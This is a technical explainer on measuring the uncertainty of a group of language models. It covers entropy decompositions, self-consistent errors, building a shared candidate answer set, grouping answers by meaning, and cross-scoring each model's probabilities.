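# Combining the uncertainty of different language models over a common set of answers

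## Uncertainty in one model and in a group of models

Language models give right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose, so people who rely on them want a number that rises when an answer is likely to be wrong. The field of uncertainty quantification tries to supply such numbers. Most of its methods examine one model at a time. A smaller body of work puts the same question to several different models and combines their outputs into a measure of the group's uncertainty, partly because a second model often does not repeat a mistake that the first makes confidently.

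### The distribution behind an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole continuation. To produce an answer, the software either takes the most probable token at each step or draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Either way, the user sees one answer. If the question is the capital of Rwanda, the answer "Kigali" looks the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.51.

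Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number. For answers y with probabilities p(y),

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose that only two answers are in play, Kigali and Butare (another Rwandan city). Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two answers can have. With 0.9 and 0.1 it falls to 0.47 bits, and with everything on one answer it is zero. It makes no difference which answer is the right one: 0.9 on Butare gives the same 0.47 bits as 0.9 on Kigali.

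Uncertainty is harder to measure for text because one answer can be worded in many ways. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which are different strings with separate probabilities. Entropy over strings would count the choice between these wordings as uncertainty, but the entropy over answers is what matters to a user.

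### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even for the best possible predictor given the same input. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with the flip of a fair coin, where no extra context or training data would let a model do better than 50%. Epistemic uncertainty arises when a model lacks something that better training could have supplied. For example, a model has epistemic uncertainty if it divides its probability between Kigali and Butare when asked for the capital of Rwanda, a question with a settled answer.

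Both have an exact form in terms of loss. A model's loss on a question is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, the expected loss splits in two, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out:

expected loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution, and no model can get below it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log₂ (p(y)/q(y)), which is zero only when q equals p. It measures the excess loss, and so the epistemic uncertainty. A few cases in bits show how differently these quantities behave from the entropy of the model's own distribution:

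| Question | Model's probabilities | Entropy of the model's probabilities | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 heads, 0.5 tails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.9 heads, 0.1 tails | 0.47 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Capital of Rwanda | 0.5 Kigali, 0.5 Butare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capital of Rwanda | 0.1 Kigali, 0.9 Butare | 0.47 | 0 | 3.32 |

An even split over heads and tails has the same entropy as an even split over two cities, although learning more could remove all of the uncertainty about the city but none about the coin. Entropy is even more misleading for the confident wrong answer, which has the largest epistemic uncertainty in the table but an entropy of only 0.47 bits. Filling in the last column requires the true probabilities, so every practical method uses a substitute for its values.

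The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less settled than the formula suggests. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought, several of which contradict each other. Some researchers take "best possible predictor" to mean the best model within a chosen class, given unlimited data. They therefore count error as aleatoric when it comes from the whole class being too simple, and a developer who takes "aleatoric" to mean irreducible will not try to fix it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure against the true distribution instead, so they count the limits of a model class as epistemic. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a wider family of loss functions.

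Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only "given the same input", so changing the prompt can reduce it. Vashurin and colleagues use the example "Who won the race?", which doesn't say which race. Even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over several winners, so the uncertainty is aleatoric for that prompt. It shrinks once the user names the race, without any retraining.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that a fully calibrated model's average entropy equals its average loss. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all the cases in which it gives a token 70%, that token comes next in 70%. A calibrated model can still make confident errors on particular questions, since it is wrong on one in ten of the answers to which it gives 90%. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge. A predictor that ignores the context and always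 outputs the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated but almost useless. Yang and colleagues cite findings that training on human feedback may damage calibration, so chat models may not be well calibrated.

### Errors that one model repeats

A popular way to gauge a model's uncertainty is to randomly sample many answers to the same question and see whether they vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute the entropy over the meanings of the sampled answers. They claim to detect only confabulations, their term for false answers that are also arbitrary, so that another sample is likely to give a different answer.

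This method cannot detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the model's own distribution, q, but does not show how far q is from the truth. If a model gives Butare a probability of 0.999, fifteen independent samples will all be Butare about 98.5% of the time, and in that case the entropy of the samples is zero.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well various uncertainty scores separate wrong answers from right ones. They took each model's most probable answer, drew fifteen more at random, and labelled a wrong answer "self-consistent" if all sixteen had the same meaning. They measured separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Across four models and two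 sets of questions, entropy over meanings reached 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

Some of that drop was inevitable, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their consistency, which the score treats as a sign of correctness. Their result for a score built from the models' token probabilities is more informative. That result also fell, from 0.65–0.86 on the varying errors to 0.46–0.63 on the self-consistent ones, so access to a model's probabilities does not by itself solve the problem.

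It may help in some cases, though. The fifteen samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.5, which sharpens the distribution. For an answer one token long, this turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into roughly 0.988 and 0.012, and all fifteen samples then agree on the favoured answer about 83% of the time. Some "self-consistent" errors could therefore hide another answer to which the model gives a tenth of its probability.

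Tan and colleagues studied the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that varying errors became much rarer as size grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Those models date from 2024 and their error rates are out of date, but the limit on what sampling can reveal applies to models of any size. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also documents false answers that come with high certainty and recur across different settings.

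An outside point of comparison is necessary, and another model is the obvious candidate. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, MIT graduate student Kimia Hamidieh says that getting the same answer from ChatGPT repeatedly does not make it correct, but that a different answer from Claude or Gemini gives some sense of the epistemic uncertainty.

### From copies of one network to a mixed group

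An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined. Ensembles are much older than language models and were first used to improve accuracy. Random forests, for instance, combine many decision trees, each trained with some randomness. Researchers once used various mechanisms to make the members of neural-network ensembles differ. More recently, as *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) recounts, they have often just trained several copies of one architecture from different random starting weights.

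In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used such copies to measure uncertainty. They trained several networks (five by default) on the full training set, each with its own random starting weights and its own shuffling of the data, and averaged their output probabilities. Giving each network a different random resample of the data, as is standard with decision trees, made the results worse, perhaps because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The averaged predictions were at least as well calibrated as those of the more laborious Bayesian methods of the time, and they became less confident on inputs unlike the training data.

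The usual explanation for why disagreement between copies of a network indicates uncertainty is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution over all possible settings of the network's weights. Updating the prior on the training data gives a posterior, which ranks the settings by how plausible they are given the data. If the plausible networks make different predictions for some input, the data are not enough to determine the right prediction. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, but separate training runs produce networks with different weights, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes these networks as approximate samples from different regions of the space of weights.

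Lakshminarayanan and colleagues offered their ensemble method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. They pointed out that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and moves towards selecting it, whereas an ensemble combines the models and can be expected to do better when none of them is true.

The copies also capture less than "plausible models" suggests, because they share their data and architecture and can differ only through the randomness of training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) makes this point about their disagreement. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested how much this limitation matters. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted versions of the training data, several times per version, and separated the variation due to the data from the variation due to the random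 seed. The seed accounted for most of the variation in their experiments, which would explain why plain copies work as well as they do. However, their theory assumes that the model family contains the true process, which isn't guaranteed for language models.

Few people can apply the recipe to large language models, since every extra member requires another training run. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use existing models. Their main group has five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, all from different developers: Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Such models differ in skill, in their training data and in the later training that makes them follow instructions. They also have different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens, so their token probabilities cannot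 be matched directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues study several cases between the two extremes, from copies that differ only in their seed to pairs of similar-sized Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

A mixed group can expose errors that copies of one network would all inherit from the same data, but it loses the statistical interpretation. Hamidieh and colleagues derive their measure by assuming a distribution over models whose average prediction equals the truth. Five models that five companies happened to release are not draws from that distribution or any other that someone could specify. Vashurin and colleagues, who use a mixed group of four, concede that ensembles only approximate a posterior, "especially when they consist of different pretrained models".

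If four models out of five favour Kigali, that does not make Kigali 80% likely, because the four may have learned from much the same web pages. Disagreement may also come from one weak model on a question that the others answer easily. Hamidieh and colleagues try to limit this problem by choosing models of similar size and performance and giving them equal weight. An error that every member makes with equal confidence does not show up as disagreement, whether or not the members are copies. The uncertainty of a mixed group therefore has to be tested on questions with known answers to justify using the group.

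### The steps of the task

Getting from several language models (the members of the group) to a usable measure of uncertainty takes five steps, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Draw up a single list of possible answers, the common candidate set, and merge the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Obtain each member's probabilities over that list, including its probabilities for answers that only other members proposed.
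3. Combine these distributions into one for the group, for instance by averaging them.
4. Split the entropy of the result into the doubt within the members and the disagreement between them.
5. Test the outcome on questions with known answers, using calibration for the combined probabilities and AUROC for the uncertainty scores.

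## Why the models need one set of answers, and how to build it

If three models answer a question with three different cities, the vote is a three-way tie, which can arise in at least two ways. Each model may have given its own city a probability of 0.98, in which case at least two of them are confidently wrong. Or each may have spread its probability evenly over the same three cities, and their answers differed by chance.

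*CoE* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that are individually unsure from models that are certain but disagree, because the two situations call for different remedies. Better prompts or more varied sampling may help when models are individually unsure, but reducing each model's own doubt does not resolve a conflict between models that are already certain.

Votes still carry some information. *CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on multiple-choice questions, and compared the entropy of the votes with the entropy of the averaged distributions. For pairs of small models, vote entropy separated right from wrong answers slightly better (AUROC 0.775 against 0.757). With three or more models, the entropy of the averaged distributions did better, reaching 0.840 with all eight. In groups of three commercial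 models, vote entropy did better again, but only by 0.005.

Probabilities can be combined only if they refer to the same outcomes. For example, one model's distribution might cover Kigali and Butare, while another's covers Kigali, "the city of Kigali" and Gisenyi. The two models' probabilities for "the city of Kigali" can't be averaged because the first model's is missing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an answer to which the first gives a positive probability. Entropies can be computed over separate lists, but they are hard to compare because the maximum is 1 bit for two answers and 3 bits for eight.

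### When unseen answers count as impossible

Drawing samples from each model does not by itself give distributions over the same answers. Take two models that both hold 0.5 on X and 0.5 on Y, and draw one answer from each. Suppose the first yields X and the second Y. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged distribution minus the average entropy of the individual ones. In bits:

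| | First model (X, Y) | Second model (X, Y) | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One draw each, unseen answers at zero | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The models are identical, but in these draws they seem to disagree completely. The total of 1 bit is correct only by luck, because half of the time both draws give the same answer and all three quantities are zero.

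With ten draws from each model, the false disagreement in this example would shrink to about 0.04 bits on average, but it stays large when many answers are possible. If two identical models each spread their probability evenly over 100 answers, an answer drawn from one has a 9.6% chance of appearing among ten draws from the other. Assigning unseen answers zero probability then produces about 0.9 bits of disagreement, close to the maximum of 1 bit for two models. Yu and colleagues do this with ten samples per model. It probably does little harm with a handful of multiple-choice options, but the risk of false disagreement is greater for open questions.

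A common fix is smoothing, which adds a small count to every answer so that none has a probability of zero. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses smoothing when identifying language models from their one-word answers. Adding 0.01 or 0.1 worked equally well there, while adding 1 lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. In the example with X and Y, adding 0.1 still leaves 0.59 bits of false disagreement, while adding 1 leaves 0.08. The larger count is no better in general, because two models that really were certain, one of X and the other of Y, would produce the same draws, and smoothing would shrink their real disagreement to 0.08 bits too.

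Vashurin and colleagues avoid the guess by having every model compute a probability for every candidate answer (cross-scoring), because an answer missing from a model's samples may still have substantial probability under that model. This requires a list of candidates, which can be built in several ways.

### Options fixed in advance

Some tasks supply the list of answers, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, the labels of a classification task, or yes and no for a forecast. Every model then uses the same answers, so nobody has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

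*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". It takes a model's raw scores for the three labels, exponentiates them, rescales them to sum to one and computes the entropy, without repeated sampling. The rescaling discards the total probability that the model gave the three labels. A model that gave them 0.02 in total can end up with the same three numbers as one that gave them 0.98, although the first would most likely have written something else.

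Offering options can also change which questions the models can answer. A model that cannot produce the capital of Rwanda unaided may identify Kigali in a list, or reach it by ruling out the alternatives. Its entropy over the options is then lower than it would be over free answers. Asking some of the questions both with and without the options would show how large the effect is.

The format can also bias answers more crudely, through a model's preference for one letter. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes a model that answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Such a model appears to know the answers to questions whose correct option is "A". Across an ensemble, these questions come out right or wrong together, as they would if the members lacked the same knowledge. The preference stays with the letter when the options move, so showing the options in several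 orders and averaging each option's probability over those orders should weaken the bias.

A fixed list may also lack the right answer. If the options for the capital of Rwanda are Butare, Gisenyi and Musanze, the members can agree on one of them with an entropy near zero and all be wrong.

For open questions about images, *CoMet* (2026) takes its candidate answers from existing datasets. It clusters similar questions and treats every answer within a cluster as a candidate for every question in that cluster, so "a cat" and "a bird" both become candidates for "what is in this image?". Unlike a list generated by a model, this list doesn't depend on prompts or sampling settings. The method works for questions that recur with different images, but for a question about one particular fact, the dataset may have no similar question with the right answer.

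### Pooling the answers that members propose

When no list of possible answers exists, the models can generate one. Vashurin and colleagues sample ten answers from each model for each of five clarified versions of a question, which gives 200 answers for their mixed group of four models. They pool the answers and remove duplicates, but record which model produced each answer and how often.

The duplicates must be removed because each member next assigns a probability to every entry. If "Kigali" were on the list thirty times, its probability would be counted thirty times. The repetition counts are used to estimate the entropies. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p(y) over draws, so an answer that was drawn six times must enter the average six times. Different tokenizers are not a problem at this stage, because the list for a mixed group consists of plain strings, and each member splits them into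 its own tokens when it scores them.

The main advantage of the union is that it includes any answer that at least one model produces. If only one of five models produces the right answer, the other four still have to assign it a probability. The union also doesn't require knowing the possible answers beforehand.

A nearly certain model adds one answer to the common set, while a model that produces guesses or rambling text may add ten. The extra answers need not give that model more influence if each model has its own distribution and a fixed weight. But if all the samples are pooled in a single tally, a model with more samples has more influence. Yu and colleagues take the same number of samples from every model.

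Stray answers can also distort a score that depends on the length of the list. Yu and colleagues divide the group's entropy by log₂ J, its maximum for J classes of answers, to put different questions on one scale. Suppose that three members give ten answers each and that the thirty answers split evenly between two classes. The entropy is 1 bit, and the normalized score is 1. If one of the thirty answers had fallen in a third class instead, the entropy would rise to 1.18 bits but the normalized score would fall to 0.74. Classes that came from only one member are worth counting and inspecting before anyone relies on such a score.

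### Grouping answers by meaning

The pooled list still has "Kigali", "Kigali, Rwanda" and "The capital is Kigali" as separate entries. The usual way to merge them is to test for two-way entailment, grouping two answers if each implies the other. This test typically uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another.

Vashurin and colleagues compare each pooled answer with one representative of every existing class. If the NLI model predicts entailment in both directions, the answer joins that class; if it matches no class, it starts a new one. Each language model's probability for a class is the sum of the probabilities it assigns to the answers in that class.

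They group the answers once, for all members together. If each member's answers were grouped separately, nothing would ensure that the classes matched across members, and an average over them would be meaningless. Sun and colleagues' overview describes grouping each model's responses separately, but their formal definition groups them collectively, as the averages in it require. Yu and colleagues also group the pooled responses, with a language model as the judge.

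If each answer is compared only with one representative of each class, the classes depend on the order in which answers arrive. *HEDGE* (2025) avoids this by checking every pair and merging matches transitively. If a matches b and b matches c, all three form one class, even if a and c don't match directly. However, one mistaken match can fuse two classes. The number of checks also grows quickly, since forty distinct answers make 780 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes 1,560 comparisons. *HEDGE* also has an alternative that takes less computation. It runs a sentence encoder once per answer to turn it into a vector, and groups answers whose vectors point in similar directions.

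NLI models and sentence encoders tend to fail in opposite directions. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) tested both on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers, with similarity scores up to 1. NLI models gave an average of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." Sentence encoders gave an average of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because the key fact had been changed. An NLI model is therefore liable to count paraphrases as different answers, which inflates the entropy, while an encoder is liable to merge contradictory answers, which understates it.

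*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports a case in which this inflation pushed the entropy close to its maximum, even though the samples agreed almost unanimously that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Several samples gave the correct answer but added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. The short answer does not imply those details, so two-way entailment rightly failed. The remedy was to extract a short answer from each response before grouping. Another attempted improvement, putting each answer into a template with the question, made the NLI model miss entailment even between nearly identical answers, probably because it had not been trained on that format.

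In a mixed group, this failure looks like disagreement between models. When one model varies its own phrasing, false splits raise that model's entropy. But if one model always answers "Kigali" and another always writes a full sentence with some history, the split separates the two models, and they appear to disagree confidently even though they agree. The obvious sign is a high disagreement score on questions where a person who reads the answers finds no conflict. Instructing all models to answer in a few words prevents much of this.

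Entailment may not be worth using for short answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) compared it with exact matching of normalized text on two sets of trivia and search questions. Entailment lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points, though the comparison used one small NLI model and a better one might reverse the result. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% were clearly wrong. Such an audit is easy to repeat for any group, and it should also include pairs that the tool kept apart.

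Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder for this job that reads the question along with the answer. They sampled answers from Llama 3.1 8B, had another model mark them right or wrong, and trained the encoder to place two right answers to a question close together and a wrong answer far from both. Using it in existing uncertainty scores improved results in 120 of 126 test settings, and the best variant reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. But the training pairs never include two wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues argue that the encoder learns equivalence in general, but the training does not directly teach it to recognise when two models make the same mistake, which is necessary when combining models.

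Even if the judge makes no errors, someone has to decide which differences between answers put them in separate classes. For example, "April 1994" implies "1994" but not the reverse, so two-way entailment separates them, although they agree if the question asks for the year. It is better to choose which differences count before seeing which choice gives the better score.

### How many answers to draw

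If a member gives an answer probability p, then n independent draws miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1, ten draws miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to bring that below 5%. Drawing from other members helps if they can also produce the answer. When five members each give it 0.1, ten draws from each miss it only 0.5% of the time. If only one member can produce the answer, finding it reliably still takes more draws from that member. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the same formula for equally common types, and warns that people easily mistake unseen types for nonexistent ones.

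McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that ten draws, the typical number in this literature, are often too few. In their simple model, the most common meaning is twice as probable as the second, three times as probable as the third, and so on. With five possible meanings, ten draws miss about one of them on average. In tests on five language models, the entropy of the observed frequencies in ten draws was too low on average, compared with an estimate from 100 draws that also used the models' probabilities.

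For a group that relies on frequencies, the shortfall lowers the total and also tends to inflate the measured disagreement, which is the difference between the group's entropy and its members' entropies. Each member's distribution is estimated from only ten draws, while the averaged distribution uses everyone's draws, so the members' entropies tend to be underestimated by more than the group's. The X and Y example is an extreme case of this bias.

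A correction starts from the missing mass, which *SENECA* (2026) defines as the probability that the next draw gives an answer not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of answers seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If ten draws give Kigali seven times, Butare twice and Gisenyi once, the estimate is 0.1. The estimate is unreliable at the extremes. If all ten answers are the same, it is 0, although ten draws would miss an alternative with a probability of 0.1 about a third of the time. If all ten are different, it is 1, which leaves no probability for the answers that did appear.

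McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with one based on entailment scores to cover such cases, and use the result to correct the entropy upwards. The correction reduced the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 0.80 on a set of biomedical questions. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) finds that most of the gain from a similar correction comes at the smallest sample sizes.

### A class for everything else

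The missing mass can go into a leftover class, "none of these", so that a member's probabilities sum to one without treating the list as complete. Cross-scoring does this more directly, by adding up a member's probabilities for all the listed answers and assigning the remainder to the leftover class. Vashurin and colleagues do not rescale their class probabilities to sum to one, so the remainder can still be calculated from them. The remainder overstates the missing mass because it also includes the probability of every wording of "Kigali" that no model sampled.

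A leftover class can hide disagreement. Two members that both give it 0.4 seem to agree, but one may put most of that probability on Kampala and the other on Bujumbura. A large leftover is better treated as a reason to draw more answers, or as a warning that the right one may be missing, than as another candidate. A small leftover doesn't guarantee that the right answer is on the list. If every member gives that answer almost no probability, it will be missing from the list but add almost nothing to the leftover.

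Vashurin and colleagues use an "other" class when a model lists the facts that a damaged story might have contained. The model may propose up to four mutually exclusive possibilities. It adds "other" only if these leave out plausible ones, and it must describe what "other" includes and excludes. The same rules would suit a list of answers.

### Texts with no finite list of answers

Two biographies of the same person almost never imply each other in full, so grouping by two-way entailment would put nearly every draft in its own class. In some of their runs, Vashurin and colleagues also cut each pair of answers to 100 tokens before checking entailment, so the check would miss any difference after that point. A long derivation that ends in a number is easier to group, because the number can stand for the whole text. Long texts without such a short final answer need something other than a common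 set of answers.

One option is to measure how similar the models' whole responses are, which gives a degree of disagreement but no probabilities. Another is to have every model score the same responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems* (2025) averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens under each model, then averages the results across models. The highest-scoring response is the one whose exact wording has the highest average log-probability per token. Dividing by length keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they have more tokens, but the scores don't form a probability distribution, so they have no entropy.

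*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) keeps proper distributions by treating every possible string as an outcome. It combines the models at the level of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because bytes are the same whatever tokenizer a model uses. There are too many strings to list, so the method extends many partial texts in parallel and concentrates on those that look promising under the combined distribution. However, these distributions are over wordings rather than meanings.

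It is also possible to hold one text fixed and compare two models token by token along it. At every position both models receive the same preceding text, and each gives its probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary then serves as the common set of outcomes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, measure the disagreement between the two distributions P and Q by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

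JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q).

This is the same measure as in the X and Y example. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is 0.53 bits. Li and colleagues count the positions where the divergence exceeds a threshold, which they set for each family of models on a small validation set. They then convert the count into a confidence score, which starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each counted position until it reaches its minimum of 0.05 at ten.

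They tried this on written solutions to mathematical problems and measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error averaged 13.0% over eight models and four problem sets, compared with 32.7% to 42.4% for standard scores built from the writer's own token probabilities over the whole text. But the fixed formula does not suit every case, and the error was 28.3% for Qwen2.5 32B on one hard set of contest problems.

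If the probabilities from the model that wrote a text are not available, Li and colleagues count the places where two other models from one family disagree when reading it. On solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2, this method had a calibration error of 13.7% to 16.3%, compared with 32.1% to 40.2% for the confidence DeepSeek-V3.2 stated in words. The method assumes that the count relates to accuracy in about the same way from one pair of models to another.

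Comparing models token by token is narrower than comparing them over a common set of answers. It counts a disagreement between "so" and "therefore" just as it counts a disagreement between two numbers. Longer solutions have more tokens on which the models can disagree, so the count may partly reflect length. Both models also continue existing text, so the comparison misses cases where one would have taken a different approach from the start. If that text contains a wrong step, both models may agree on everything that follows from it.

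## Getting each model's probabilities for the same answers

Once the models have a common set of candidate answers, each model must assign a probability to every answer in the set. Cross-scoring is the most direct way to get these probabilities.

### How cross-scoring works

Vashurin and colleagues take four steps for each pair of a member and a candidate:

1. Give the member the question and append the candidate, as if the member had written it.
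2. Split the candidate into tokens with the member's own tokenizer.
3. Look up the log-probability of each of these tokens, given the question and the candidate's earlier tokens.
4. Add up these log-probabilities, leaving out the tokens of the question.

For member m, question x and candidate u, this gives

log p_m(u) = Σ log p_m(u_t | x, u_1, …, u_{t−1}),

where u_t is the candidate's t-th token under that member's tokenizer and the sum runs over all of its tokens. Suppose that one member splits "Kigali" into two tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If "Kigali" is a single token for another member, with a probability of 0.21, the two results are still comparable because both refer to the same string.

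The sum should include the token that marks the end of the answer. Without it, the result is the probability that the response *begins* with "Kigali". That already includes the probability of "Kigali, Rwanda", so adding the probabilities of the two strings would count the second one twice.

Cross-scoring adds no sampling error, because the members generate nothing at this stage, but it takes a lot of computation. With four members, five clarified versions of the question and up to 200 candidates, Vashurin and colleagues may need 4,000 scores per question. They also rescore each member's own answers, instead of reusing the probabilities recorded during generation, so that all the probabilities come from the same procedure.

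Long answers get low scores because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings in a class helps offset this, but it leaves out any wording that isn't on the list. An answer that people write in many ways, such as a date, therefore loses more probability to unlisted wordings than a one-word name does.

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens gives numbers that are not probabilities of the answer and that depend on how each tokenizer splits it. It would turn the 0.40 above into 0.63, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.8, and leave the other member's 0.21 unchanged. Vashurin and colleagues do not divide by length. Making the wordings uniform beforehand is safer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put five worked examples in the prompt to show the model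 whether to answer with a phrase or a sentence.

### Rescaling can change the winner

The scores for the listed answers rarely sum to one. Take three members and three answers, A, B and C, with these invented scores:

| | A | B | C | Total | A, rescaled | B, rescaled | C, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model 2 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
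| Model 3 | 0.006 | 0.534 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.223 | 0.038 | 0.467 | 0.503 | 0.413 | 0.083 |

Rescaling divides each score by the member's total, so that every row sums to one. Averaging the raw scores gives B as the group's answer, by 0.223 to 0.205, while averaging the rescaled scores gives A, by 0.503 to 0.413.

The winner changes because averaging raw scores gives each model a hidden weight proportional to its total. Model 3, the only one that favours B, counts twice as much as model 2 (0.60 against 0.30). Rescaling gives all three the same weight. A high total may reflect only a model's style, not knowledge that would justify the extra weight. A model that always answers in one or two words puts most of its probability on a few short strings, which are likely to be on the list. A model with more varied phrasing spreads the same belief over many strings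 that were never sampled.

Rescaling assumes that the missing probability would divide among A, B and C in the same proportions as the listed part. This is reasonable if the remainder consists of other wordings of these answers and no answer has many more of them than the others. But it can be badly wrong for model 2, which has 0.70 outside the list. If all of that belonged to unlisted wordings of B, the model's true distribution over A, B and C would be 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03, making B its most likely answer. If the 0.70 belonged to a fourth answer, or to "I don't know", rescaling would leave out the model's most likely response.

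Vashurin and colleagues do not rescale, and they take the string with the highest average probability as the group's answer. Not rescaling also affects their entropies, which average −log₂ of the class probability over the sampled answers. If the probabilities of the listed answers total 0.30, every term is log₂(1/0.30) = 1.74 bits higher than it would be after rescaling. Some of this increase may reflect real doubt about answers missing from the list, but it is an artefact if the missing probability lies on paraphrases of listed answers.

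The rescaled row can be checked with little extra work against the samples that a group draws to build its list. If about 70% of model 2's own samples fall in class A, 20% in B and 10% in C, the row describes model 2 well. If the proportions differ much from these, or if many samples fit none of the three classes, the list needs more wordings, more answers or a leftover class.

### Other sources of probabilities

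Cross-scoring requires access that many models do not offer. There are three common alternatives:

| Source | Access needed | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-scoring | Probabilities of a supplied text | None for a given list |
| Option letters | Probabilities of the next token | None for a given prompt |
| Answer frequencies | Text only, many runs | About 0.10 for a true probability of 0.3 and 20 runs |
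| Stated percentages | Text only, one or a few runs | The number may vary between runs |

**Option letters.** For a multiple-choice question, the software can end the prompt with "Answer:" and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token. Since each option is a single letter, answer length and competing wordings no longer matter. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, divide each letter's probability by the sum over all letters and compute the entropy of the result. They avoid the softmax function, which is meant for a network's raw scores and exponentiates values before rescaling them. Softmax would turn probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24, making the model look far less certain than it is.

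Option order still biases the probabilities. Moore and colleagues shuffled the options of their survey questions but showed every model the same order. In a group, a shared preference for the first option would then look like agreement. Giving each model its own random order would instead make that preference look like disagreement, so averaging each model's probabilities over several orders is still better.

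Post-training, which teaches a text-predicting base model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, adds a more serious bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. The expected calibration error of the letter probabilities averaged 6% for the base models and 22% for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Most of the increase remained without the chat format, so the training itself was mainly responsible.

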